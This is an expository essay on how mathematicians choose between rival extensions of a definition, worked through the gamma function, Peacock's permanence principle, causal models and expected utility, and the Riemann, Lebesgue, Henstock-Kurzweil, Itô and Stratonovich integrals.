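# Choosing between rival generalizations in agent foundations

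## What a generalization is, and what can count in favour of one

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents, beliefs, goals and causes are. An agent is anything that forms a picture of the world and acts on that picture to bring something about, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Researchers look for exact definitions of these notions and prove theorems about them, using probability theory, logic, decision theory and the theory of causality. They usually start in a simple setting, such as one with finitely many possible worlds or one where causes never run in a circle. A definition can often be extended beyond that setting in several ways that disagree.

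Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, met this difficulty in 2021 with finite factored sets, a theory of time and causality whose definitions work for finite sets. Garrabrant saw three ways to define the theory's central relation for infinite sets, which all agree on finite sets but differ on some infinite ones. Garrabrant leaned towards one of them because of a conjecture that it would preserve certain algebraic laws that the other two break. AXRP's podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (June 2021) also has a section on the infinite case. Mathematicians generalizing other concepts have often had to work out whether preserving a few laws is a good enough reason to choose a definition, and what other reasons there could be.

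A *generalization*, or *extension*, of a definition is a new definition that covers further cases and agrees with the old one on the old cases. Two generalizations are *rivals* if they disagree on some of the new cases. Choosing between rivals is different from choosing between constructions of the same object. A textbook can introduce the sine function through a power series or through the geometry of the circle, and the function is the same either way. Timothy Gowers, in *Two definitions of 'definition'*, discusses constructions that people choose because they have properties already familiar from naive experience, and holds that usually many will do and none is more correct than the others. That seems right for the sine, but it doesn't apply to rivals, because the theorems change with the choice.

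Counting can be generalized from finite to infinite collections in more than one way. Two finite collections have the same size if their members pair off one to one, and a finite collection is always larger than any proper part of it. No notion of size for infinite sets can keep both facts, because the whole numbers pair off with the even numbers (1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on), which are only a part of them. Georg Cantor's cardinal numbers, the standard choice, keep the first fact, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. The theory of numerosities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Numerosities* sketches for countable sets, keeps the second fact instead.

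### Exponents and factorials

The expression 2^3 is short for 2 × 2 × 2. This definition gives 2^(1/2) no meaning, because a product can't have half a factor. But it implies that a^(m+n) = a^m a^n for whole numbers, and if we require the same law to hold for fractions, only one real value of 2^(1/2) is possible. By the law, 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2) = 2^1 = 2, so 2^(1/2) must be √2 or −√2. It can't be −√2, because the law also makes it equal to 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/4), and the square of a real number is never negative. The same reasoning gives 2^0 = 1, 2^(−1) = 1/2 and a value for every other fraction. The law alone doesn't determine 2^x for irrational x. That requires a further condition, such as that 2^x always increases with x.

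Even in this favourable case, extending exponents to fractions breaks a rule. For whole-number exponents, (a^m)^n = a^(mn) for any base a, but this can fail when an exponent is a fraction. If a = −1, m = 2 and n = 1/2, the left side is 1^(1/2) = 1 and the right side is (−1)^1 = −1. Textbooks usually avoid this by defining fractional powers only for positive numbers.

The factorial behaves differently. For a whole number n, n! is the product 1 × 2 × … × n, and the aim is to find a smooth function that fills in the values between whole numbers. By convention, the function's argument is shifted by one, so the requirements are f(1) = 1 and f(x+1) = x f(x), which together give f(n) = (n−1)!. The usual answer is the gamma function, Γ(x). But Γ(x)(1 + 0.1 sin 2πx) also satisfies both requirements, because the sine wave repeats whenever x grows by 1 and is zero at whole numbers. Different waves give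 infinitely many other solutions. At x = 5/4, the gamma function is about 0.906 and the wavy version is about 0.997.

In 1922 Harald Bohr and Johannes Mollerup found a condition that leaves only gamma. A positive function is log-convex if the graph of its logarithm never bends downwards. The Bohr-Mollerup theorem is that gamma is the only log-convex function on the positive numbers that satisfies the two requirements. The proof is a squeeze. Take a whole number n ≥ 2 and a number x between 0 and 1. On a graph that never bends downwards slopes can only increase from left to right, so the slope of log f from n to n+x lies between its slope from n−1 to n, which is log(n−1), and its slope from n to n+1, which is log n. Written out for f itself:

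(n−1)^x (n−1)! ≤ f(n+x) ≤ n^x (n−1)!

By the recurrence, f(n+x) is x(x+1)…(x+n−1) times f(x). So f(x) lies between two bounds whose ratio is (n/(n−1))^x. This ratio goes to 1 as n grows, so f(x) can have only one value. That value is the limit of n! n^x / (x(x+1)…(x+n)), one of four formulas for gamma that, according to Gronau (2003), essentially go back to Leonhard Euler.

How much the theorem settles depends on the reasons for wanting log-convexity. One reason is that the whole-number factorials already have a discrete version of the property, since (n!)² is never more than (n−1)! × (n+1)!. But someone might instead want a function that is finite everywhere. Gamma goes to infinity at 0 and at every negative whole number because it satisfies the recurrence, which at x = 0 would require 1 = f(1) = 0 × f(0). A function that is finite everywhere must therefore break the recurrence somewhere.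 In 1894 Jacques Hadamard gave such a function, H, which is smooth on the whole line and still gives the right factorials. It satisfies H(x+1) = x H(x) + 1/Γ(1−x), where the extra term is zero at the positive whole numbers and generally nonzero between them.

Geometry provides an independent check on an extension of the factorial to fractions. For whole k, the ball of radius 1 in 2k dimensions has volume π^k / k!, which for k = 1 is π, the area of the disc. If the extended factorial has the right value at k = 3/2, the formula should also give the volume of an ordinary ball, 4π/3 or about 4.189.

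| Function | Recurrence for all x > 0 | Log-convex for x > 0 | Finite for every real x | Value at 5/4 | Volume of the ordinary ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | yes | yes | no | 0.906 | 4.189 |
| Gamma × (1 + 0.1 sin 2πx) | yes | no | no | 0.997 | 4.189 |
| Hadamard's function | no | no | yes | 1.015 | 4.531 |

Hadamard's function fails the check, and the wavy function passes only because its wave happens to be zero at 5/2, the point that matters for the ball.

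### Seven things to look for

The considerations at work in these small cases come back in much harder ones, together with a few others.

- A *preserved theorem* is a theorem about the old concept that still holds for the extended one, as the recurrence does for gamma.
- A *test example* is a particular new case on which people have a firm view of what the answer should be. The volume of the ball is one. A single example can rule a candidate out and still leave several standing.
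- *Fruitfulness* is a matter of how many further theorems, methods and connections a definition leads to. The reference article *Gamma function* grants that infinitely many extensions of the factorial exist and puts gamma ahead as the most useful in practice.
- The *intended application* is the use for which people wanted the extension in the first place. Somebody who needs finite values on the negative numbers has a reason to look at Hadamard's function that a geometer lacks.
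- A *uniqueness theorem* is a proof that only one extension satisfies a stated list of conditions. It moves the argument from the definitions to the conditions.
- *Triviality* is the failure of a definition so permissive that nearly everything satisfies it. Suppose that someone calls s "a sum" of an infinite series if the terms, in some order, add up to s. For finite sums this changes nothing, since order doesn't matter there. But by a theorem of Bernhard Riemann, every real number is then a sum of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …
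- *Ease of use* covers whatever makes a definition quick to learn, to compute with and to combine with what people already know.

### Keeping the old laws

In 1830, the Cambridge mathematician George Peacock turned the survival of old laws into a principle. Under his "principle of the permanence of equivalent forms", equations that are general in form and hold in arithmetic, where the letters stand for positive whole numbers, should still hold when the letters stand for anything whatever. *Peacock's Principle as a Conservative Strategy*, by the philosopher Iulian Toader (2026), explains that the exponent law is one of Peacock's own examples. Hermann Hankel adopted the principle in 1867, renamed it the permanence of formal laws, and used it as a guide for extending number systems.

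Trouble came early. Euler had already produced a series that adds up to m whenever m is a positive whole number and in general fails to do so for other values:

(1−a^m)/(1−a) + (1−a^m)(1−a^(m−1))/(1−a²) + …

Peacock answered him in 1830, 1833 and 1845, with a different argument each time. He claimed that the gamma function extends the factorial's recurrence to all values, including negative ones, and dismissed Adrien-Marie Legendre's restriction to positive values. Where the gamma function breaks down, Peacock said that the function's "constitution" changes. Toader objects that, by Peacock's own standard, an equation whose constitution changes doesn't qualify for permanence.

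The most famous exception is the quaternions. William Rowan Hamilton wanted to multiply lines in three-dimensional space, and he rejected constructions from 1831 and 1835 because they broke the distributive law, a(b+c) = ab + ac. In 1843 he resolved to keep that law and at first hoped to keep the commutative law, ab = ba, too. He could not find a satisfactory product that kept both, and ended with a system in which ij = k but ji = −k. Bertrand Russell concluded in 1903 that the principle of permanence was "simply a mistake".

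Toader thinks this verdict misreads the principle. He takes Peacock, Hamilton and Hankel all to mean that one should keep laws as far as possible and give one up only when the reasons for dropping it outweigh the reasons for keeping it. The evidence for this is fairly good in Hankel's case. *Hankel's principle as an anti-Kantian program* (Toader, 2026) points out that Hankel used the words "as far as possible" and mentioned a rival system by Hermann Scheffler in which multiplication commutes but does not always distribute over addition. Hermann Schubert was stricter, holding that the rules of arithmetic have no exceptions, and so refused to count quaternions as numbers.

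The quaternions don't refute the principle as Toader reads it, but on that reading it also settles less. Hamilton and Scheffler each kept a law that the other gave up, and "keep what you can" gives no reason to prefer either system. Usefulness mattered to Hamilton, who held that the more advanced applications of his calculus needed both the distributive and the associative law.

*Permanence as a Principle of Practice* (Toader 2024) reconstructs an argument Giuseppe Peano made in 1910 about how much a generalization can preserve, even in principle. If every statement true of the whole numbers were also true of the fractions, the fractions would be whole numbers. For instance, no whole number lies between 1 and 2, but a fraction does. So no real extension can preserve every truth about the original numbers. As Toader notes, the argument doesn't show that any *law of calculation* has to be given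 up.

In 1919 Hans Hahn pointed out that "carry over the old rule" doesn't settle how to generalize, because two rules can agree on all the old cases and disagree on new ones. Among fractions that stand for whole numbers, such as 4/2 and 6/3, b/a and b'/a' are equal exactly when ba' − ab' = 0. A second rule adds the condition that b divided by a leaves the same remainder as b' divided by a'. The two rules agree on these fractions, because the remainders are always zero. (Hahn used remainders of smallest absolute size, which makes no difference to the point.) When the rules are extended to all fractions, 1/3 equals 2/6 by the first rule but not by the second, since the remainders are 1 and 2. Hahn recovered uniqueness by also requiring multiplication to be one-to-one. Multiplying either 1/3 or 2/6 by 18 gives 6, so they have to be the same number.

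Peano argued, more practically, that a new calculus should resemble the old ones as much as possible, so that a student has to learn only the differences. This is the criterion of ease of use, and Peano applied it mainly to notation. He supported two Italian colleagues' proposal for a uniform vector notation and criticized Gottlob Frege's two-dimensional logical notation for hiding familiar properties of "and". Neither notation caught on, but Frege's logic did, in other symbols. This suggests that ease of use is a better criterion for choosing how to write a concept than for choosing the concept itself.

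### Exactness, proofs and fruitful definitions

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague everyday or scientific concept with an exact one. He required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. The similarity need not be close. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which had included whales, with a narrower one because more general truths hold of the narrower class. Carnap called a concept fruitful if it figures in many general laws or theorems. He ranked simplicity last, to be considered only as far as the other three requirements allow.

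Carnap's requirements for explication need some adapting for mathematical generalization, because a mathematician starts from a concept that is already exact. On the old cases, similarity becomes full agreement with that concept. On the new cases there are often only expectations, so similarity means getting the test examples right. A sufficiently fruitful definition can still override an expectation, as in Carnap's example of zoologists defining fish to exclude whales.

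Imre Lakatos, in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), looked at where better definitions come from. His main case is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. The formula holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but not for a square picture frame (16 − 32 + 16 = 0). One can save it by declaring that a frame is not a polyhedron, which Lakatos called monster-barring, or one can look at the proof, which begins by removing a face and stretching the rest flat. This step works for a cube but not for a frame, so the proof supplies the concept the theorem needs, that of a solid whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. His other case is the concept of uniform convergence in analysis, which he also traced to the repair of a faulty proof.

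This may not generalize far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* (2026) records the objections that Lakatos's sample was very narrow and that it is unclear how to extend his account to contemporary mathematics. A concept defined to suit one proof may also be useless elsewhere. The flattening condition proved useful more widely because the property behind it, having the overall shape of a sphere, turned out to matter throughout topology.

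Jamie Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, asks what makes a definition "natural" or "right", words that mathematicians use freely. His simplest example is the prime numbers. At school, a prime is a number p other than 1 that only 1 and p divide evenly. For positive whole numbers, this is equivalent to a second property: whenever p divides a product bc, it divides b or c. The two properties are not equivalent among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. There, 2 still has no proper factors, but it divides 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) without dividing either factor. Number theorists gave the word "prime" to the second property and called the first "irreducible", although the first was the older and more familiar definition. Tappenden's explanation is that the most significant facts about primes turned out to depend on the second property.

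Tappenden also gives an example of a definition that looks bad but isn't. For an odd prime p and a whole number n, the Legendre symbol is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise, it is 1 if n leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p, and −1 if it doesn't. The symbol shortens formulas, and Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight generalization of it to cut one of Carl Friedrich Gauss's proofs from eight cases to two. Its three-case definition makes it look like just a trick for this purpose, but it also has good algebraic properties and later turned out to be a special case of the Artin symbol, the central function in a far more general theory. Tappenden concludes that whether a definition is natural is itself a mathematical question, which can't be settled by looking at the wording.

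This is persuasive, but hard to apply when choosing today. The evidence for the Legendre symbol took well over a century to arrive. Fruitfulness is easiest to judge when the choice no longer matters much, so a young field has to guess at it.

### Probability, causes and decisions

The example of a greenhouse is enough to introduce the concepts from probability, causality and decision theory that agent foundations relies on. On a given night, the greenhouse has frost with probability 0.2. Two thermometers hang inside, and each shows "low" with probability 0.9 if there is frost and 0.1 if there isn't. Their errors are independent.

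Each thermometer shows "low" with probability 0.26, but if the left one shows "low", the probability that the right one does too rises to about 0.65. For someone who already knows that there is frost, the right one shows "low" with probability 0.9, whatever the left one shows. This is an example of *conditional independence*. X and Y are independent given Z when learning Y does not change the probabilities for X for someone who already knows Z.

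A *causal graph* is a drawing with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here an arrow runs from frost to each of the two thermometers. In the basic theory, which owes much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the arrows never form a loop, and you can read conditional independences off the drawing. The thermometers are connected only through frost, so they are independent given frost.

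A *structural causal model* adds the mechanism. It is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. In the greenhouse, frost depends only on noise and occurs with probability 0.2, and each reading matches the true state with probability 0.9 and is flipped otherwise. If there are no causal loops, one can solve the equations in order, causes before effects.

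An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. We model it by replacing the variable's own equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. If somebody holds an ice cube against the left thermometer until it shows "low", the probability of frost stays at 0.2 and the right thermometer still shows "low" with probability 0.26. By contrast, seeing a low reading without intervening raises the probability of frost to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

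*Expected utility* connects probabilities to choice. The agent gives each outcome a number for how good it is, weights the numbers by their probabilities, adds them up for each available action, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose frost in an unheated greenhouse has utility −10 for the owner, a night of heating has utility −3, and heating prevents all damage. Without a reading, leaving the heater off has expected utility −2 and turning it on has −3, so the owner should leave it off. After a low reading, leaving it off has expected utility of about −6.9, so the owner should turn it on. If the owner knows that the ice cube caused the low reading, the expected utility of leaving the heater off is −2 again.

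## The integral: Riemann, Lebesgue, Henstock-Kurzweil, and Itô against Stratonovich

The integral of a positive function over an interval is the area under its graph. If the function f is continuous, there are two ways to find it. One is to cut the interval from a to b into short pieces, multiply the length of each piece by a value that f takes on it, and add up the products. The sum approaches the integral as the pieces shrink. The other is to find an antiderivative, a function F whose derivative is f, and calculate F(b) − F(a). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the two answers are equal. This can fail for discontinuous functions, for which there are several competing extensions of the integral.

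### Two failures of Riemann's integral

In 1854 Bernhard Riemann turned the first method into a definition that doesn't assume the function is continuous. We cut [a, b] into finitely many pieces and choose a point t, the *tag*, in each. The Riemann sum is the total, over all the pieces, of f(t) times the piece's length. A number A is the Riemann integral of f if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every Riemann sum whose pieces are all shorter than δ is within ε of A, whatever the tags.

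*Notes on Probability Theory* (2014) motivates a stronger integral with Dirichlet's function, which is 1 at every rational number and 0 at every irrational one. Every subinterval of [0, 1], however short, contains both kinds of number, so rational tags give a Riemann sum of 1 and irrational tags give 0. The example matters, even though hardly anyone needs the area under such a graph, because the function is a limit of Riemann-integrable ones. List the rationals in [0, 1] as r₁, r₂, … and let f_n be 1 at the first n of them and 0 elsewhere. Each f_n has Riemann integral 0, but the f_n increase to Dirichlet's function on [0, 1], which has no Riemann integral.

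The second failure concerns the fundamental theorem of calculus. In 1881 Vito Volterra constructed a function V whose derivative exists everywhere and is bounded but has no Riemann integral. The construction removes an open interval of length 1/4 from the middle of [0, 1], then one of length 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining pieces, then one of length 1/64 from the middle of each of the four pieces left, and so on. The gaps have total length 1/4 + 2/16 + 4/64 + … = 1/2, so the set C of remaining points also has length 1/2, although it contains no interval. V is zero on C. In each gap, V starts from either end like x² sin(1/x), where x is the distance from that end, and the two halves join smoothly in the middle.

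The factor x² flattens V near C, so V′ = 0 at every point of C. Inside the gaps, however, V′ contains a term ±cos(1/x), which swings between −1 and 1 ever faster as x shrinks. Any piece with a point of C in its interior therefore contains values of V′ close to 1 and close to −1. These pieces have a total length of at least 1/2, so changing the tags can move the Riemann sum by about 1, however fine the division. The Riemann sums therefore have no limit, even though the antiderivative gives V(1) − V(0) = 0. Henri Lebesgue's *On a generalization of the definite integral* (1901) starts from the observation that not all derivatives are integrable in Riemann's sense.

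### Lebesgue's construction and null sets

Lebesgue's method divides the vertical axis instead of the horizontal axis that Riemann's divides. To integrate a bounded function f over [a, b], we choose levels l₀ < l₁ < … < l_n that span the values of f and are at most ε apart. For each i, we take the set of all x with l_i ≤ f(x) < l_(i+1), multiply the size of this set by l_i, and add up the products. Using l_(i+1) in place of l_i changes the total by at most ε(b − a), so the sums converge as ε shrinks, however discontinuous f is.

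The difficulty is now to define the "size" of a set, because the sets can be far more complicated than intervals. Building on work by Émile Borel, Lebesgue covered a set with a finite or infinite list of intervals and added up their lengths. The *outer measure* of the set is the greatest lower bound of all such totals. Its *inner measure* is the length of the whole interval minus the outer measure of the part of the interval outside the set. When the two are equal, the set is *measurable* and the common value is its measure. A function is measurable if, for all α and β, the set of points where its values lie between α and β is measurable. Every bounded measurable function has a Lebesgue integral.

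A *null set* is a set of measure zero. The rationals in [0, 1] form a null set, because we can list them as r₁, r₂, r₃, … and cover r₁ with an interval of length ε/2, r₂ with one of length ε/4, and so on. The lengths add up to ε, which can be as small as we like. Dirichlet's function therefore has the Lebesgue integral 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Lebesgue's *Leçons sur l'intégration et la recherche des fonctions primitives* (1904) gives an example of a null set that is too large to list, the numbers between 0 and 1 whose odd-placed decimal digits (the first, third, fifth and so on) form a repeating pattern. The set is that large because the even-placed digits are free. Each pattern gives only a null set, since fixing the odd-placed digits cuts the available length to a tenth at every other digit. The repeating patterns can be listed, so these null sets together still form a null set.

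Changing a function on a null set never changes its Lebesgue integral. The Lebesgue integral also handles Volterra's example, a bounded derivative that has no Riemann integral. In his 1902 thesis, *Intégrale, Longueur, Aire*, Lebesgue proved that every bounded derivative is Lebesgue integrable and that integrating it recovers the original function.

### Six conditions, and what happens without the last

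In his 1904 book, Lebesgue started from a list of properties the integral should have, rather than from a construction. He asked whether one could assign a number to every bounded function on every finite interval so that those properties held.

1. Shifting the function and the interval by the same amount leaves the integral unchanged.
2. The integrals of f from a to b, from b to c and from c back to a add up to zero.
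3. The integral of f + g is the integral of f plus the integral of g.
4. If f is never negative and b > a, the integral from a to b isn't negative either.
5. The integral of the constant function 1 from 0 to 1 is 1.
6. If the functions f_n increase towards f, their integrals tend to the integral of f.

The first five conditions give the constant 1 the integral b − a and give a larger function an integral at least as large, so the integral of f must lie between the lowest and highest Riemann sums for every division of the interval. If f is Riemann-integrable, the only such value is Riemann's. Condition 6 extends the argument to coverings by infinitely many intervals, so the size of a set must lie between its inner and outer measures. When those are equal, the conditions determine the size. This is a uniqueness theorem for the integral of bounded measurable functions, like the Bohr-Mollerup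 theorem for the gamma function.

Lebesgue was uneasy about the sixth condition. It seemed to him less simple and less necessary than the others, and he didn't know whether it followed from them. He wrote that if it was independent, one should look for a simpler replacement and ask whether some integral satisfying only the first five might be just as useful.

Stefan Banach showed in 1923 that the sixth condition is independent. John Hopfensperger (2021), in *Topological Invariant Means on Locally Compact Groups*, gives a modern proof for functions on a circle, here of circumference 1. For each whole number k, cover the rational points of the circle with open intervals of total length less than 1/k, and let E be the set of points that lie in every covering. E is a null set, but it is large in the sense that any finite number of rotated copies of E have a point in common, by a theorem of René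 Baire.

Let f be the function that is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. If we rotate f in finitely many ways and average the results, the average is 1 at a point common to all the rotated copies of E. It is 0 somewhere else, because finitely many null sets can't cover the circle. Conditions 1 to 5 require only that the integral lie between the lowest and highest values of every such average, so they allow f to have any integral from 0 to 1. Banach's rival integral gives f the value 1, and the Hahn-Banach theorem, a general result about extending linear functions, supplies consistent values for all other functions. The rival agrees with the Riemann integral on every Riemann-integrable function but disagrees with the Lebesgue integral on f, which has Lebesgue integral 0 because E is a null set.

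Without condition 6, one can integrate every bounded function on the line, measurable or not, but in many incompatible ways and with no procedure for computing the values. Giuseppe Vitali proved in 1905 that some functions cannot be integrated if condition 6 is kept. Put two points of the circle in the same class if a rotation by a rational fraction of a full turn takes one to the other, and let P contain exactly one point from each class. Rotating P by every rational fraction of a turn gives an infinite list of copies that don't overlap and together fill the circle. If P had a length, every copy would have the same length, and the lengths would have to add up to 1, but adding the same number infinitely often gives either 0 or infinity.

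So no notion of length can cover every set, be unchanged by shifts and be countably additive, meaning that the lengths of non-overlapping sets add up even for an infinite list of sets. One could give up invariance under shifts by assigning length 1 to every set that contains one chosen point and 0 to every other set, but this is useless as geometry. Banach's approach, which gives up countable additivity instead, works on the line and in the plane. It fails in three dimensions if rotations must also preserve volume because, by the Banach-Tarski paradox, one ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that can be rearranged into two balls of the same size.

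Lebesgue's solution doesn't cover every set. This rarely matters in practice, because explicitly described functions in ordinary analysis are practically always measurable. In 1904 Lebesgue didn't know whether non-measurable sets existed, and Vitali's non-measurable set depends on choosing a point from each of uncountably many classes without any rule. Other applications have led people to drop other conditions. The Choquet integral, for example, drops condition 3 to handle measures that aren't additive.

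### Henstock-Kurzweil and the fundamental theorem

Lebesgue's integral still can't recover every function from its derivative. Let F(x) = x² sin(1/x²) for x ≠ 0 and F(0) = 0. This function has a derivative everywhere. At 0 the derivative is 0, and elsewhere it is

F′(x) = 2x sin(1/x²) − (2/x) cos(1/x²)

By the fundamental theorem, the integral of F′ from 0 to 1 should be F(1) − F(0) = sin 1, or about 0.841. But F′ is unbounded near 0, and its Lebesgue integral doesn't exist. The Lebesgue integral is defined by integrating the positive and negative parts of a function separately, and both results must be finite. For F′ both are infinite. At the points where 1/x² equals π/2, 3π/2, 5π/2 and so on, F takes the values 2/π, −2/(3π), 2/(5π), …. The total rise and fall of F between these points is therefore at least (2/π)(1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …), which diverges, and the integral of |F′| is at least as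 large as that total.

An older method, due to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, also gives sin 1 for this function, by integrating from a small number h to 1 and letting h go to zero. It works because the function has only one bad point. But a derivative can have bad points packed as densely as Volterra's set C, and in 1912 Arnaud Denjoy found a much more elaborate process that integrates every derivative. In 1957 Jaroslav Kurzweil published an equivalent definition that makes one small change to Riemann's, and Ralph Henstock arrived at it independently.

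The Henstock-Kurzweil integral changes Riemann's definition by letting δ depend on the tag. The integral of f is A if, for every ε > 0, there is a positive function δ(t) such that every sum in which each piece lies within δ(t) of its own tag t is within ε of A. Pierre Cousin proved in 1895 that such divisions always exist. For Dirichlet's function, one sets δ(r_n) = ε/2^(n+1), where r_n is the nth rational. The pieces with tag r_n then have total length at most ε/2^n, so the whole sum is at most ε and the integral is 0.

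The fundamental theorem now has a short proof. Given ε > 0, if F has a derivative at t, there is a δ(t) > 0 such that F(v) − F(u) differs from F′(t)(v − u) by at most ε(v − u) whenever u ≤ t ≤ v and both u and v are within δ(t) of t. Over the pieces of any division of [a, b] that respects this δ, the differences F(v) − F(u) add up to F(b) − F(a), and the errors add up to at most ε(b − a). So the integral of F′ is F(b) − F(a) for every derivative F′.

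The Henstock-Kurzweil integral extends Lebesgue's on an interval of the line. A function is Lebesgue integrable exactly when both it and its absolute value are Henstock-Kurzweil integrable, and the function's two integrals are then equal. Edward McShane found that also allowing tags outside their pieces yields exactly Lebesgue's integral.

### Why Lebesgue's integral became the standard

| | Riemann | Lebesgue | Henstock-Kurzweil |
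|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet's function on [0, 1] | no integral | 0 | 0 |
| Volterra's derivative on [0, 1] | no integral | 0 | 0 |
| F′ for F(x) = x² sin(1/x²) on [0, 1] | no integral | no integral | sin 1 |
| Derivatives it integrates back | only the Riemann-integrable ones | all bounded ones, and unbounded ones if \|F′\| has a finite integral | all |
| Dominated convergence | only if the limit is integrable | yes | yes |
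| Complete space of functions | no | yes | no |
| Works wherever there is a measure | no | yes | no |

If preserving the fundamental theorem decided the matter, Henstock-Kurzweil would have won. It also shares the main limit theorems on the line. One of them is dominated convergence: if f_n tends to f at every point and all the |f_n| stay below a single integrable function, then the integrals of f_n tend to the integral of f. (Some such bound is necessary. The function that is n between 0 and 1/n and 0 elsewhere has integral 1 for every n, but it tends to 0 everywhere.)

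The Henstock-Kurzweil integral is worse than the Lebesgue integral for restricting functions to subsets. A Lebesgue-integrable function remains integrable on every measurable subset of its domain. But F′ has a Henstock-Kurzweil integral over [0, 1] and none over the set where F′ is positive, because the finite value sin 1 depends on cancellation between positive and negative parts.

The Lebesgue and Henstock-Kurzweil integrals also differ in completeness. A space of functions is complete if every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. This matters because people often solve an equation by constructing a sequence of approximations, and then need to know that the sequence has a limit. Lebesgue-integrable functions form a complete space if the distance between f and g is the integral of |f − g| and functions that differ only on a null set count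 as the same. Henstock-Kurzweil integrable functions don't form a complete space under their usual distance, which is the largest absolute value of the integral of f − g from a to x over all x. Smooth functions can converge uniformly to a continuous function that has no derivative anywhere. Their derivatives then get arbitrarily close to one another in this distance, but no integrable function is their limit.

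The early successes of Lebesgue's integral were of this kind. In *L'évolution de la notion d'intégrale depuis Lebesgue*, Frigyes Riesz (1949) recalled that most mathematicians at first stayed with the classical integral and its immediate generalizations. He thought the first application to draw wide attention, apart from those by Lebesgue and Pierre Fatou, was perhaps a theorem that he and Ernst Fischer found independently in 1907. A function's Fourier coefficients are the strengths of the sine and cosine waves that make it up. By the Riesz-Fischer theorem, any list of numbers whose squares have a finite sum is the list of coefficients of some function whose square is Lebesgue integrable. Riesz called the theorem a permanent return ticket between two infinite-dimensional spaces. With Riemann's integral, going from the list back to a function can fail, because the function may not be Riemann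 integrable.

Lebesgue's integral proved fruitful, in the previous section's sense, within a few years, when Lebesgue used it to prove theorems about trigonometric series. J. C. Burkill's obituary *Henri Lebesgue* describes this subject as the branch of analysis where a more powerful integral promised the most, and singles out three theorems from Lebesgue's first substantial paper on it. One is that if a trigonometric series represents a bounded function, its coefficients are the function's Fourier coefficients.

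Lebesgue's method also assumes very little about the space on which the functions are defined. The sums depend on the space only through its measure, so the points can be anything. Riesz credits Maurice Fréchet with taking this step in 1915 and gives the needs of probability theory as a reason others followed. In modern probability, a probability is a measure with total 1 and an expected value is an integral. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), a history of the book that gave the subject its standard axioms, therefore goes back to the measure theory of Borel and Lebesgue. The Henstock-Kurzweil definition, by contrast, requires pieces that shrink around their tags, and a bare set of outcomes lacks the structure to define such shrinking.

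Borel, whose measure theory Lebesgue had built on, proposed a rival that did not need these general sets. He defined the integral of a bounded function through approximating polynomials, and he treated unbounded functions by enclosing their singularities in small intervals, somewhat as Cauchy had. This method integrates functions such as (1/x) sin(1/x), whose positive and negative parts both have infinite integrals, and Borel held that any wider scope of Lebesgue's method was illusory. According to Burkill, Lebesgue replied in 1918 that Borel's process for unbounded functions was too indefinite and could be made to give an integral any value. The objection resembles Riemann's theorem on rearranging series. When a finite result depends on infinite amounts cancelling, the definition has to specify the order in which they cancel. The Henstock-Kurzweil integral meets this objection by making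 the permitted length of each subinterval depend on its tag.

Other integrals kept a role alongside Lebesgue's. Lebesgue gave Denjoy's integral a long chapter in the second edition of his *Leçons* (1928), treating it as a supplement for problems about derivatives. Riemann's integral is still used in teaching, which *A Sequential Approach to the Henstock Integral* (2016) attributes to the preparation Lebesgue's theory requires and the ease of picturing Riemann's sums. Lebesgue had argued in 1904 that his definition was in a sense the simpler one, because it brings out the integral's most important properties, whereas Riemann's brings out only a method of calculation. His argument has held up well for research, though students seem to find Riemann's definition simpler.

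### Integrating against noise

The Lebesgue and Henstock-Kurzweil integrals are equal for every function that has both, but they differ in which functions they can integrate. The Itô and Stratonovich integrals, both in everyday use for random noise, can give different values for the same integrand.

In an integral ∫ f dg, we multiply values of f by changes in another function g instead of by lengths. If g(t) is the price of a share and f(t) is how many shares somebody holds, the integral is the profit. If g is smooth and f is continuous, the sums have the same limit wherever we put the tag in each piece. The lecture slides *An Introduction to Probability and Stochastic Processes* point out that this fails when g is *Brownian motion* (or the Wiener process), the standard model of accumulated noise. Brownian motion W starts at 0 and moves continuously. Its change over any stretch of time is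 normally distributed with mean 0 and variance equal to the length of the stretch, and is independent of everything that happened before.

The simplest case that shows the problem is ∫ W dW from time 0 to T. Divide the time into n equal steps and write W_j for the value of W at the start of step j. If we evaluate W at the start of each step, as Kiyosi Itô's definition requires, each term of the sum is

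W_j (W_(j+1) − W_j) = ½(W_(j+1)² − W_j²) − ½(W_(j+1) − W_j)²

When we add up the terms, the first part on the right collapses to ½W(T)². The second part adds up to half the sum of the squared changes. Each squared change has mean T/n and variance 2(T/n)², so their sum has mean T and variance 2T²/n, which goes to zero as n grows. The sum of squares therefore settles on T itself, and Itô's integral is

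∫ W dW = (W(T)² − T)/2

Ruslan Stratonovich's definition evaluates the integrand at the middle of each step. Averaging the two end values gives the same limit with shorter algebra, because ½(W_j + W_(j+1))(W_(j+1) − W_j) equals ½(W_(j+1)² − W_j²). The sum telescopes, and the integral is W(T)²/2. For a smooth g, each change is of order 1/n, so the squared changes sum to order 1/n and vanish in the limit. Itô's and Stratonovich's rules therefore agree on all the old cases and differ only when the path is as rough as Brownian motion.

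Each rule preserves a theorem that the other loses. Stratonovich's keeps the ordinary chain rule, so ∫ g dg = g²/2 if g starts at 0. In Itô's calculus the chain rule has an extra term, and the change in h(W) is h′(W) dW + ½h″(W) dt.

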